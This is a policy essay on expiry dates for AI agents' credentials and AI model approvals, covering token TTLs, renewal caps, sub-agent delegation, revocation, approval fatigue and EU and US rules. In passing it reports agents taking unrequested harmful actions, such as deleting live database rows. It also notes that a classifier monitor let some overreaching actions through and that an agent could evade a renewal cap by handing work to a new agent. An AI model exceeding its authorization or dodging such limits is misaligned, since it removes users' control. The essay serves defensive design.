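For the careful reviewer in the earlier example, p is 2%, d is 89% and f is zero. At $100 an hour, a ten-hour review costs $1,000, so it pays off only if a bad permission would do more than about $56,000 of harm before the next date. That much harm is plausible from an agent that can move money, but not from one that books meeting rooms. A one-hour check that caught only 40% of bad permissions would pay off if the harm exceeded $12,500.

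Shorter terms make each review harder to justify, because H covers only the harm that could occur before the next expiry date. Halving the term roughly halves the harm one review can prevent, while the review takes the same resources. The objection that reviews take too many resources is therefore strong against frequent, detailed reviews of low-risk permissions, but much weaker where a single bad renewal could do serious damage.

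Where reviews are worth doing, someone has to pay for enough reviewers. Texas charges river authorities and some self-funded agencies the cost of their own reviews, so part of the funding grows with the workload. A regulator could also charge AI developers for their reviews, as long as the fee is the same whether it renews or refuses an authorization.

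## Writing expiry into an AI agent's credentials

When permissions expire every 15 minutes, staff can't review each renewal, so software renews them. An expiry rule for agents therefore has to limit renewals as well as how long each token lasts.

### What an agent's token permits

The simplest credential for a program is an API key, a fixed secret that works much like a password. Anyone who has the key can use it, and it generally works until somebody cancels it by hand. An access token has tighter limits, with a scope that lists the actions it allows and a time-to-live (TTL) that sets how long it lasts. A calendar agent might hold a token that lets it read events, but not change them, for 15 minutes. Its software may also hold a longer-lived refresh token for getting new access tokens.

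Scopes are often much broader than the user's request. Surapani and colleagues give the example of "files.read", which doesn't specify which documents the user meant, what the task was, or that access should end when the task does.

### Renewal by a program

An agent that works for eight hours on 15-minute tokens uses 32 of them. The user's login produces the first, and software obtains the other 31 through automatic renewals that no one reviews.

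A cap on renewals brings a person back into the process. If each token lasts t minutes and the software may renew it R times, access ends after

(R + 1) × t minutes.

An agent whose 15-minute token can be renewed eight times loses access after 9 × 15 = 135 minutes. It then has to stop or ask for a new authorization.

| Token life | Renewals allowed | Longest run without a person | Longest use of a stolen access token |
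|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | Unlimited | No limit | 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 31 | 8 hours | 15 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 8 | 135 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 8 | 45 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 8 hours | None | 8 hours | 8 hours |

The last column applies only if the thief doesn't also have the refresh token. Token life also affects how quickly a user can withdraw permission, because some servers verify only a token's signature and expiry time, without checking with the issuer whether it has been cancelled.

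*AI Agent Identity Is Being Solved Backwards* (Artis, 2026) recommends limiting how many times an agent can renew a token. Tokens last five minutes by default, each renewal must keep the same scope or narrow it, and the system logs every renewal. Artis created this design and supports it with a calculation about 100 agents that finish each task in two minutes but hold 15-minute tokens. A stolen token would still work for 13 minutes after each task, which adds up to more than 21,600 hours over 1,000 rounds a day.

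That total is too high, because only 720 consecutive two-minute rounds fit in a day. The corrected figure is 15,600 hours. Five-minute tokens would reduce it to 3,600 hours, and cancelling each token when its task ends would bring it close to zero, so the argument for short tokens still holds.

The cap should apply to the whole task. If the count restarts with each new agent, an agent near the limit can hand the task to a new one and and so avoid the cap. The cap should also suit the length of ordinary tasks. If most of a company's agent tasks finish within two hours, a 135-minute cap will interrupt few of them and still stop an agent that is stuck or forgotten. A 30-minute cap could interrupt many more and cause approval fatigue.

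Software can make some useful checks at each renewal. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* describes a design in which the system loads the organization's latest rules before every scheduled run, so an agent does not keep working under an outdated policy. A token issuer could also refuse a refresh if the project has closed or the agent's owner has left. These checks detect only the problems they were programmed to find, so they are not a full reassessment, but they can identify cases that a person should examine.

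### Passing permission to sub-agents

An agent with a large job may divide it among sub-agents, each of which needs its own permission. If a sub-agent's permission lasts longer than the one it came from, the original end date means little. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a rule against this. Every delegated permission must have a finite TTL, and

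τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ,

where τᵢ is the TTL at one step of the chain and τᵢ₊₁ is the TTL at the next. The range of permitted actions can likewise stay the same or shrink at each step, but never grow. The Section 702 certifications lacked this safeguard.

The inequality alone does not prevent a sub-agent's permission from outlasting the agent's, because a TTL is a length of time. Suppose an agent receives 60 minutes of access at 9:00 and gives a sub-agent 60 minutes at 9:50. This satisfies the rule, but the sub-agent's permission runs until 10:50, 50 minutes after the agent's ends. Tallam's design avoids the problem by checking the whole chain before each action and allowing only what is unexpired at every step, so the sub-agent loses access at 10:00. A system that checks only the sub-agent's token should compare end times instead of durations.

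*AGENTCAP* (2026) describes tokens that follow this approach. A sub-agent's token cannot expire later than its parent's or start with a larger call budget, and it must permit fewer further handoffs. A token that permits three handoffs can therefore start a chain of at most three sub-agents.

Limits on each sub-agent don't necessarily limit the task as a whole. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the purchase to two sub-agents, each allowed to buy one. Both stay within their limits, and the user ends up with two items. The paper proposes a shared record in which a sub-agent reserves the purchase before making it. The system has to check the remaining quantity and reserve it in a single step, or both sub-agents could reserve the same item. A cap on renewals needs a shared count for the same reason.

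For work that lasts weeks, Tallam's design uses a series of short permissions that a controller renews at intervals. The system logs each renewal, so an auditor can see how often the controller renewed the agent's access and what that access included each time. But a program can approve every renewal, so the log alone does not show that anyone reassessed the permission. The system can also suspend an agent and send a decision to a person, and a drafter could require both steps at, say, every twentieth renewal.

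The design also lets each permission within a chain have its own TTL. An agent could keep the right to read a database for eight hours but lose the right to change it after one. Tallam tested the software that makes these decisions, though not with a live agent, and the rule that authority can only narrow held in every trial.

### Expiry by clock, task or event

A token expires at a set time, regardless of how far the work has progressed. Surapani and colleagues point out that a request may be valid as the first step of a task but not as the fiftieth, after several handoffs. They recommend also considering how long the task should last, when the user approved it, when the system last checked its policies and how many actions the agent has taken.

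Permissions can instead end with the task or at a specified event. Besides a change of model, Surapani and colleagues suggest events such as a change to the agent's instructions, a leaked credential and an unusual pattern of calls. They would also require a new approval when an agent gains a tool, because an agent approved to read a calendar might later be able to make payments without any change to its own code. GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, already uses expiry by event. According to its *Token expiration and revocation*, the site automatically cancels a valid token if somebody posts it in a public repository.

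Each kind of rule can fail, as these invented cases show.

| Permission ends | Main advantage | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| At a set time | It ends even if nobody is paying attention | An agent's token expires while it is moving customer records, leaving half in the old database |
| When the task is finished | No access is left over | An agent that watches an inbox for complaints never finishes, so it never loses access |
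| When a specified event occurs | It can respond to new information | A thief copies a token from a laptop, and nothing triggers its cancellation |

The three rules work better together, with permission ending as soon as any one of them applies. The time limit then covers tasks that never finish and events that nobody detects. An agent can avoid stopping halfway by checking before each step that its token will last long enough, and renewing it first if necessary.

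### Stopping work already under way

Even a well-timed expiry may not stop what an agent has already started. Suppose an agent schedules a payment for midnight and the user withdraws its permission at 11 p.m. If the payment service checks the permission only when it accepts the job, the money will still go out.

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, tested this problem with a small program that schedules an action and then receives an order to cancel. They compared three ways of stopping it:

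- **Cancelling the task:** The program acknowledged the cancellation, but the action went ahead in both runs.
- **Also withdrawing the original permission:** This prevented any new permissions, but the scheduled action still went ahead in the one run.
- **Also telling the receiving service to refuse:** The service rejected the action in both runs.

The refusal also worked after a restart, and against a process that had loaded the permission records before the withdrawal. The experiment shows that the final check has to happen where the action takes effect. The actions were harmless test records on a local system, so the experiment does not measure how often commercial services would let such actions through.

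Withdrawing permission is harder when a sub-agent works for several people. If Alice and Bob have both authorized a sub-agent and Alice withdraws, Bob's work should continue, but Alice's unfinished jobs should not continue just because the sub-agent still has Bob's permission. Zhu and Wang's method lets a job continue only if another permission already covers it and the system formally moves the job to that permission. If a service can't confirm that it has stopped everything, the method reports the result as indeterminate, however long the operator waits.

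Existing agent software offers weaker controls. According to *Airlock* (2026), work under way mostly stops only if the software doing it cooperates, and the only way to force it to stop is to kill the process. In Agent2Agent, a protocol for passing tasks between agents, an operator can ask to cancel a task, "but success is not guaranteed". In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received messages continue working after a cancellation.

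Sometimes nobody knows whether an action happened. Zhou and Zhang describe a purchase request that receives no answer. Withdrawing the agent's permission prevents a second attempt, but the first may have succeeded. They recommend keeping the request on record and treating the item as possibly bought until the service confirms whether the purchase went through.

Researchers have studied what agents remember more than what they are still allowed to do. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) classified 435 works related to agents that keep memories, credentials and other information between tasks. Only 72 (17%) addressed authority, meaning what permits a stored item to influence an action. While 269 dealt with retrieving information, only 27 dealt with rolling back the effects of bad information.

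Ding and colleagues call these counts scoping estimates, not a census. They searched for work on authority and rollback, so the real shares may be lower. Their definition of authority also covers much more than credentials, so the number of works on expiry is probably smaller than 72. However, the share of each year's works that dealt with forgetting, auditing or rollback rose from 12% in 2023 to 46% in 2026.

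### What GitHub and npm allow

Many coding agents need access to GitHub or to npm, a registry of JavaScript packages that GitHub runs. A GitHub personal access token lets a program act as the user who created it. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes fine-grained tokens, which users can restrict to particular repositories and actions, and older "classic" tokens, which can reach every repository their owner can. GitHub allows both kinds to have no expiry date. A GitHub App, which is meant for longer-lasting connections, uses tokens that expire after eight hours by default and come with a refresh token.

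| Credential | Default life | Maximum life | Is "no expiry" allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub fine-grained personal token | 30 days when created from a template link | 366 days if a template link sets an end date | Yes, unless an administrator's policy blocks it |
| GitHub classic personal token | No required end date | None, unless an administrator sets one | Yes, though GitHub recommends an end date |
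| GitHub App user token | 8 hours | None if the app's owner turns expiry off | Yes, though GitHub advises against it |
| npm token that can change packages | 7 days | 90 days | No |
| npm login session | 2 hours | 2 hours | No |

Organizations can set stricter expiry limits than GitHub does. GitHub's *Setting a personal access token policy for your organization* gives 366 days as the default maximum lifetime for fine-grained tokens that access an organization's resources. A token that breaks the policy stops working for that organization's resources, but GitHub doesn't cancel it, so it may still work elsewhere. GitHub does cancel personal tokens that go unused for a year.

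GitHub and npm have moved in opposite directions. GitHub's *New PAT rotation policies preview and optional expiration for fine-grained PATs* (2024) announced that fine-grained tokens no longer had to expire and that administrators could set maximum lifetimes of 1 to 366 days, which left the decision to each organization. On npm, tokens that could change packages had no maximum lifetime until October 2025. GitHub's *Strengthening npm security* (2025) then set a 90-day maximum and cut the default from 30 days to seven, because attackers often use long-lived tokens to tamper with widely used software.

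In November, GitHub extended the 90-day cap to existing tokens (GitHub, *npm security update*, 2025). In December, it permanently cancelled every classic npm token (GitHub, *npm classic tokens revoked, session-based auth and CLI token management now available*, 2025). Developers who still depended on one had to log in again or create a replacement with tighter limits.

A 90-day limit does little to restrict access if a token can create its own replacement. Some npm tokens could do this because they skipped two-factor authentication, the extra check that a person normally completes when logging in. A thief could use such a token to create new ones. GitHub ended this on July 31, 2026 (*Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens*, 2026), so a person now has to complete the check to create a token. An automated publishing system on 90-day tokens therefore needs a person to create a new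 one about four times a year. That person has to confirm their identity, but they don't have to consider whether the system still needs access.

GitHub comes closer to a reassessment when an organization requires an administrator to approve fine-grained tokens. The user has to justify the request, and the token can read only public material until an administrator approves it. But GitHub automatically approves requests from an organization's owners.

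According to npm's *About access tokens*, from January 2027 these tokens will no longer be able to publish new package versions directly. An agent will be able to upload a version, but a maintainer will have to approve it before anyone can install it. The maintainer can inspect the code, which is better evidence than a token renewal would provide.

GitHub's preferred alternative, trusted publishing, gives each automated job its own temporary credential, so companies have no token to renew. But the setting that specifies which workflow npm trusts stays in place between jobs. That setting is a standing permission, so a company that wants access to expire would have to put an end date on it.

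## Asking people to renew an agent's permissions

With a cap on token refreshes, a person eventually receives a permission request, but this helps only if they read it. The most detailed figures on how people answer such requests come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In manual mode, it asks the user before running most commands or changing files.

Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approve 97% of permission prompts. When the agent proposes a plan for the work, though, users reject it 39% of the time.

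A 97% approval rate, like a high renewal rate, is weak evidence of carelessness, since most commands are harmless. A plan gives the user more to disagree with, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for changes, so the higher rejection rate for plans doesn't prove that people read them more closely. But a plan usually arrives at a natural stopping point, while developers may face dozens or hundreds of permission prompts a day, often in the middle of other work. After enough prompts, people stop paying attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

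### Saved allow-rules

Many users avoid permission prompts by writing allow-rules, which are saved settings that let Claude Code run certain kinds of commands without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, and the share was rising by about one percentage point a week.

Most of these rules were very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which is almost as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send them to a stranger. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with allow-rules, so between about 24% and 48% of users had given the agent standing permission to run nearly anything.

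Other users reduced the number of prompts without writing rules. In all, 62% had either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used a mode that skips the prompts entirely, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in that mode.

When an agent asks before every action, each authorization covers only one action, the shortest term possible. These constant requests led many Claude Code users to grant permissions with no end date, much as Surapani and colleagues warned. An allow-rule that a developer writes to finish one job will probably still be in place months later.

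### How many dangerous commands people catch

Anthropic tested the permission prompts with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

The testers caught 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. An automated check blocked 937 of them, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. It missed only six that the testers caught.

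People also did worse as sessions went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but testers who approve without reading reach 50 prompts sooner, which may account for some of the drop.

The testers worked in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at work. But they knew someone was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and it has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without interruption. It doesn't report how often the testers refused safe commands.

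These prompts concerned single actions, which is the main limit on using the evidence to set expiry dates. A manager who receives two requests a year to renew an agent's access may read them far more carefully than a developer reads the fiftieth prompt of the afternoon.

Anthropic also has some evidence from real work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different kinds of work.

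### When a classifier gives the approval

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic made the automated check, called auto mode, the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. In October it announced the same default for most of its Claude apps. Users who had already chosen a different setting in Claude Code could keep it.

Auto mode uses a language model as a classifier to decide whether to block an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two stages. A fast filter blocks anything doubtful, and a slower step reasons about whatever the filter blocked. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to win approval. Some actions skip the classifier, including reading files, editing files inside the project and anything a narrow allow-rule permits.

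This moves the renewal decision from the user to the classifier. The classifier checks each action that reaches it and can refuse, which is more scrutiny than a reflexive click provides. But it evaluates actions one at a time and isn't designed to determine whether the project has ended or whether the agent should still have access to the customer database.

Auto mode also suspends the broad allow-rules without deleting them. As soon as a user switches to another mode, the standing permissions they created before August apply again, whereas an expiry date would have removed them.

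The classifier has particular trouble judging how far a user's consent extends. Anthropic tested an earlier version on 52 real actions that exceeded the user's authorization, and the classifier let 17% through, or about nine, though 52 cases are too few for a precise rate. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed. In some cases the user had approved a similar action earlier. Applying that approval to the new action renews it without review, which an expiry rule should prevent. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

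Somebody therefore has to review the classifier's rules. Anthropic writes a fixed template, the same for every customer, that governs how the classifier interprets actions and consent. Customers can edit three other parts:

- **The trusted environment:** By default this is only the code repository in use, but a company can add its own storage or internal services.
- **The block rules:** There are more than 20 by default, covering actions such as mass deletion and turning off logging.
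- **The exceptions:** These allow harmless actions that a block rule would otherwise catch.

If a company adds a storage service to the trusted list for one project, the service may still be there years later. Entries on this list need end dates and named owners, just as individual permissions do. There are far fewer entries than actions, and a single entry can affect thousands of actions, so a company can reasonably spend an hour on each entry.

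Customers can't edit the template, but they can test it with planted cases. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, did something similar for Anthropic by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding work. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, Apollo tried it on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The updated classifier caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but it also missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Because an update can make a classifier worse on some cases, it's worth retesting after every change.

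Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who already reads every prompt carefully.

### The 90-day rule for bank data

Requests that arrive months apart should cause less fatigue, but many people don't answer them. Europe has tried such requests on a large scale with budgeting apps and accounting software that read customers' bank data.

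EU rules that took effect in September 2019 let such an app see a customer's balance and recent payments for up to 90 days after the customer logged in at the bank with two proofs of identity. The app then lost access unless the customer logged in again. The UK had the same rule. Its regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), said in guidance that the purpose was to prompt customers "to reassess whether they still wish to consent". The guidance is quoted in *Reducing the negative impact of 90 days re-authentication*, an options paper from Open Banking, the body behind the UK's bank-data standards.

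Many customers dropped out at renewal. Open Banking describes one app provider that lost about 13% of its active customers every 90 days. At that rate, a provider would lose 43% of its customers over a year with four renewal dates. Some of the customers who dropped out had a lot to lose, such as a small business whose accountant could no longer see its accounts when a tax return was due.

The Paypers' *The detrimental impact of SCA and 90 day reauthentication* gives a range of 13% to 65%, depending on the type of business. Its author, Ghela Boskovich, heads FDATA Europe, a lobby group for the companies that were losing customers, so the figures may lean toward the worst cases. But she also reports what happened at one provider after the deadline, which helps to separate neglect from decision. Applied to 1,000 customers, her percentages give:

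| What the customer did | Customers |
|---|---|
| Renewed on day 90 | About 270 |
| Reconnected later | About 400 |
| Never renewed, but logged in to the app after day 90 | More than 160 |
| Never renewed and did not log in again | Fewer than 165 |

About 730 of the 1,000 had let their access lapse on day 90. More than three quarters of them later reconnected or at least opened the app, so most probably still wanted access, though a few may have logged in only to close their accounts. Counting every lapse as a decision to stop sharing data would still have been badly wrong.

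### Why regulators relaxed it

The 90-day rule created more work than it might seem, because customers had to renew separately with each bank, on different dates. Someone with accounts at four banks faced about 16 logins a year. Some banks asked more often than every 90 days, and others required a login every time the app wanted data. The European Banking Authority (EBA) notes in its *Final Report on Draft RTS Amending the RTS on SCA&CSC* (2022) that these repeated logins also hurt services that need to work while the customer is away, such as online accounting. Many AI agents also need to work while the user is away.

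From November 2021, UK banks could stop asking customers to log in again every 90 days, and the app provider had to confirm the customer's consent at the same interval instead. Customers could simply choose "yes" or "no", according to Finextra's *FCA’s amendment to the 90 day PSD2 rule comes into effect*. Only three of the 90 responses to the FCA's consultation opposed dropping the login, but the FCA's *Regulator Assessment* (2021) acknowledges that the regulator had no data to predict how many more customers would stay.

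The new question fits the rule's stated purpose better than a bank login, which establishes who the customer is but can be completed without thinking about whether the app should keep its access. A "no" is also a clear decision, unlike a missed login. The weakness is that the company asking wants the customer to say yes.

Since July 2023, the EU has required the bank login every 180 days instead of every 90. Banks can no longer ask app users to log in sooner unless they have documented reasons to suspect fraud. During the consultation, some respondents wanted to keep the 90 days because a longer interval might give a fraudster access for longer, while others wanted a year or more. The EBA had no power to abolish the renewal, because that would have required a change to the underlying law.

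When the rules changed, the EBA also let existing 90-day periods run out on their original dates, partly because requiring everyone to log in on the day of the change might have accidentally cut off some connections. An organization that changes the terms of its agents' permissions could do the same.

### Subscriptions and replaced payment cards

Bank customers often lost access they wanted, but subscribers tend to keep access they no longer want because their subscriptions renew every month by default. In *Selling Subscriptions*, Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025) found a way to observe what happens when that default changes.

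When a payment card expires or goes missing, its owner usually has to give the subscription service the new card's details. A subscription that used to renew automatically then ends if the owner does nothing. One study used records from a large US card network to follow subscribers to ten services, including newspapers, entertainment and home security. The share of the original subscribers who were still paying fell by eight percentage points a month around the time of a card replacement, compared with two points in other months.

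Some people might have moved their subscriptions to another card. But spending on groceries and gas with the replacement cards returned to its earlier level, which suggests that people had not generally switched cards.

The researchers considered two reasons why people keep paying for things they don't want. One is inattention. In their first model, a subscriber has a probability λ each month of considering the subscription, and cancels if it is no longer worth the price. The average estimate of λ was 0.18, so a subscriber takes about five and a half months on average to think about it (1/0.18). The model implies that inattention raises the services' revenue from a given group of subscribers by 87% on average.

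The other reason is effort. Let v be what the subscription is worth to someone in a month, minus its price, and let κ be the cost of the trouble involved in cancelling or renewing. Under automatic renewal, the person stays subscribed if

v > −κ.

When the card changes and staying takes effort, the person remains only if

v > κ.

The default therefore determines the outcome for anyone whose v lies between −κ and κ. Someone in the upper half of that range would like to keep the service but not enough to look for the new card, so their subscription lapses even though they never decided against it.

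Einav and colleagues can't separate the two explanations with their data, though they think inattention probably matters more. About 20% of the accounts that stopped paying for at least two months, for any reason and not only after a card replacement, came back during the 25 months of observation. That is much lower than the share of lapsed bank-data customers who returned, so most subscribers seem to have been content to let the service go. Some who wanted it back may not have bothered to resubscribe.

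Agent owners are probably even less attentive than subscribers. A subscription appears on a card statement every month, while an unused permission may not affect its owner until someone misuses it.

### What to do about unanswered requests

Open Banking proposed separate counts of successful renewals, renewals overdue because the customer had not responded, and cancellations by customers who had received a reminder. A company could keep the same counts for its agents. It would also need to look at what happened after the unanswered requests, as in these invented cases.

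| After nobody answered | Likely explanation | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The owner tries to use the agent two days later | The owner missed the request or put it off | Show the request again and restore access if the owner approves |
| The agent's weekly report stops, and another team complains | The owner has moved on, but others rely on the agent | Find a new owner, who then decides |
| Two months pass without a complaint | Nobody needs the access | Delete the permission and its settings |

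Restoring access should be easy in the first case. Boskovich complains that bank-data customers who missed the deadline had to set up the service from scratch. A company can end an agent's access on the expiry date but keep its settings for a month or two, so that a late approval takes one step and a missed email does much less damage.

### When to ask

None of these people were renewing an agent's long-term permissions, so applying the findings to agents takes some guesswork, but the evidence favors asking rarely. Einav and colleagues simulated a rule that made subscribers choose every six months whether to continue. It removed 45% of the extra revenue from inertia in the inattention model and 48% in the effort model, nearly half of what making them choose every month would remove.

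In the inattention model, people give every request their full attention. The Claude Code testers became less careful as the prompts piled up, so the other ten requests would probably achieve less than they do in the simulation. Asking for renewal once or twice a year seems a sensible starting point for an agent with modest access. An agent that can move money may need a shorter term, because more can go wrong before the next renewal date.

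It also helps to combine all of an agent's permissions into one renewal request. A person responsible for 20 permissions with 90-day terms will get about 81 requests a year if each arrives separately. If the permissions belong to four agents and the company reviews each agent twice a year, the person will get only eight. Open Banking considered a similar idea, letting customers renew several connections in one session. The danger is that the person responsible approves the whole bundle without looking at it.

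A record of what the agent used makes that less likely. The request might show that in the past six months the agent read the calendar 412 times, opened 37 customer files and never touched payroll. The software could then propose renewing the first two permissions and ending the third unless the owner gives a reason to keep it. Einav and colleagues suggest something similar for digital subscriptions, where a company might need a customer's active consent to renew an account that has been dormant for some time.

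An agent may keep running every night after its owner has stopped reading the results, so use doesn't prove that anyone still needs it. The record should therefore include what the agent produced, whether anyone opened it, and which of the agent's actions the software blocked. Keeping the permissions should take the same number of clicks as ending them, and the company that sells the agent should not control the wording of the request.

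Some requests have to come before the scheduled date. Claude Code goes back to manual approval if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. The person then gets a prompt after a long stretch without any, when something has probably gone wrong. EU banks can likewise require an early login when they suspect fraud.

Saved allow-rules could follow the same pattern. Clicking "don't ask again" might create a rule that lasts 30 days and applies to one project. When the rule expired, the user would see a list of the commands it had allowed and could renew it, narrow it or drop it.

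## Setting expiry dates on approvals of AI models and systems

An agent's permission usually covers one person's or one company's accounts. An approval of a model or system can affect everyone who uses it, but as of December 2026, few of these approvals had an end date. In most cases, someone has to review the evidence periodically, and the AI stays in use if nobody does.

| Approval or review | Does it end on a date? | What prompts a new assessment | Position in December 2026 |
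|---|---|---|---|
| EU certificate for a high-risk system | Yes, after four or five years at most | A request for an extension, or a substantial change | No renewal due, because the rules start in December 2027 |
| EU high-risk system that its own maker assesses | No | A substantial change | Same start date |
| Safety report under the EU code of practice | No | Six months for some models, or new evidence of risk | In use |
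| Waiver from US federal safeguards for AI | No | One year, or a significant change | In use |
| A company's own safety framework | No | A set interval at Anthropic, new models and large changes at OpenAI and Google DeepMind | In use |

### Certificates under the EU AI Act

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or serves a listed purpose, such as hiring or face recognition. The European Commission's *Article 44* limits a certificate to five years for systems in those products and four years for systems with a listed purpose. A certificate can be extended any number of times, each time up to the same limit, but the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must apply for each extension. A notified body, an independent assessor designated by a national government, must then reassess the system under the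 usual certification procedures.

As written, this rule should hold, because the certificate ends if the provider does nothing, and an extension requires a reassessment by a notified body that can refuse. The notified body can also suspend, restrict or withdraw a certificate early. A supplement to a certificate is valid only while the certificate is, so the rule avoids the gap that kept Section 702 surveillance running after its law expired. One weakness is that the provider chooses and pays the notified body, so a body that refuses too often may lose customers.

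But few systems will need a certificate. Makers of hiring software, exam-grading tools and most other systems on the list assess their own products, so no end date applies. Even a maker of face recognition software can generally assess its own product if it fully follows the official technical standards.

The EU has also postponed the rules. AI CERTs, a company that sells AI certifications, gives the new start dates as December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for products. A full-length certificate issued on the first day would expire in December 2031 for a listed use or August 2033 for a product, so there is no record yet of how often assessors refuse an extension.

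Most systems will probably change well before then. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is roughly a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or the system's purpose. Software that is updated monthly is therefore likely to need a new assessment before the end date.

### Safety reports under the EU code of practice

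General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, do not get certificates. Their developers can instead follow a voluntary code to meet their duties under the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code that applies to the most advanced models. Before releasing such a model, the developer sends the EU's AI Office a report explaining why the risks are acceptable. The developer then decides whether to release the model, without needing the office's approval.

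The report also has to list foreseeable conditions under which its argument would no longer hold. If one of them occurs, the developer must update the report. Other reasons for an update include a serious incident, new tools that let the model do more, and better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. A developer that deliberately changes a model has to finish the new risk assessment before releasing the change.

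A developer must also update the report on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's abilities, tendencies and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as at least as safe as one already assessed.

A company that replaces its best model every five months may never reach the six-month deadline, because each new model comes with its own report. That seems reasonable as long as people stop using the old model. The exception for unchanged models is harder to defend, because outsiders can learn to defeat a model's safeguards without any change by the developer that would prompt a review. The developer must still update the report if it has reason to think its argument has failed, but this depends on the developer noticing the problem. A fixed date would help most in this case.

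A model can stay on the market after its developer misses the deadline, unless the Commission orders the developer to restrict or withdraw it. The Commission has been able to issue such orders, and to fine developers, since August 2026. The experts who led the drafting expected only 5 to 15 companies to be subject to these duties and wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff. With that many staff and so few companies, the office could read every update closely. Outsiders cannot easily check whether it does, because companies publish only summaries of the reports, and only where necessary.

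### What companies require of themselves

The leading developers also have safety frameworks that set out when they will test their own models and what results would stop a release. The first versions mostly tied testing to measured changes. OpenAI's framework of December 2023 called for new tests after every doubling of effective compute, which is the computation used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. In its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model. In 2025 Anthropic's policy required a full assessment after a fourfold increase or six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements.

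All three companies have since moved away from these numbers. OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers new frontier models, and older ones if a significant change makes the previous report inapplicable. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework requires a further assessment when a new version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better. That duty ends when the company retires the model or deploys a more capable one. Anthropic's February 2026 policy introduced public risk reports every three to six months.

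The old thresholds were flawed because a model can become much more capable by doing more computation when it answers, without any extra training. But an outsider can check a number more easily than a phrase such as "materially better". Anthropic's calendar interval is the easiest to check, since anyone can see whether a report appeared, though a report published on schedule may still be poor. None of the three frameworks ends a released model's approval on a set date.

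### US federal waivers

US federal agencies must take precautions before using AI for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. The precautions include testing the system, assessing its impact and giving people a way to appeal. The White House Office of Management and Budget set these requirements in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum known as M-25-21. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a precaution for a particular system if following it would increase risks overall or seriously impede critical operations.

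The officer must certify each waiver every year and cannot delegate the task. The officer must also reassess a waiver if the system's circumstances change significantly, and can revoke it at any time. But the memorandum's rules on waivers don't require new evidence for the yearly certification, and they let a waiver continue even if the officer misses the certification. The officer also has a conflict of interest, because the same official granted the waiver and has a job that includes promoting AI in the agency. Ending a waiver automatically 12 months after its last certification would stop it from continuing by default, but would not remove the conflict of interest.

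A waiver granted just before the memorandum's main deadline, April 3, 2026, will first need certification in spring 2027. Agencies must report their waivers under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026), so an auditor should be able to track each one.

The deadline worked like an expiry date, because agencies had to make their high-impact AI meet the requirements by then or stop using it. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done. Several, including NASA and the Labor Department, had met the requirements, while a few appeared to have missed the deadline entirely. Others had reclassified their systems as not high-impact, which removed the requirements. According to FedScoop, the Energy Department did this for two uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants at Oak Ridge National Laboratory.

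Some of these changes may have been correct, because an assistant that drafts emails does not normally decide anybody's rights. But an agency facing a deadline has a reason to prefer the label with fewer requirements. Anyone counting outcomes should record reclassified systems separately from those that passed, and an independent reviewer should check a sample of the reclassified ones. Agencies can also avoid the requirements through pilot projects, which are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration, but the memorandum sets no maximum length.

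### Approvals proposed in Congress

No US law requires a company to get government approval before releasing a model. President Trump signed an executive order in 2026 that set up federal reviews of new frontier models, but Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the reviews as voluntary.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, 2026, as a full licensing regime in which a company could not release an advanced model until it had approval. The account mentions no end date or renewal for that approval.

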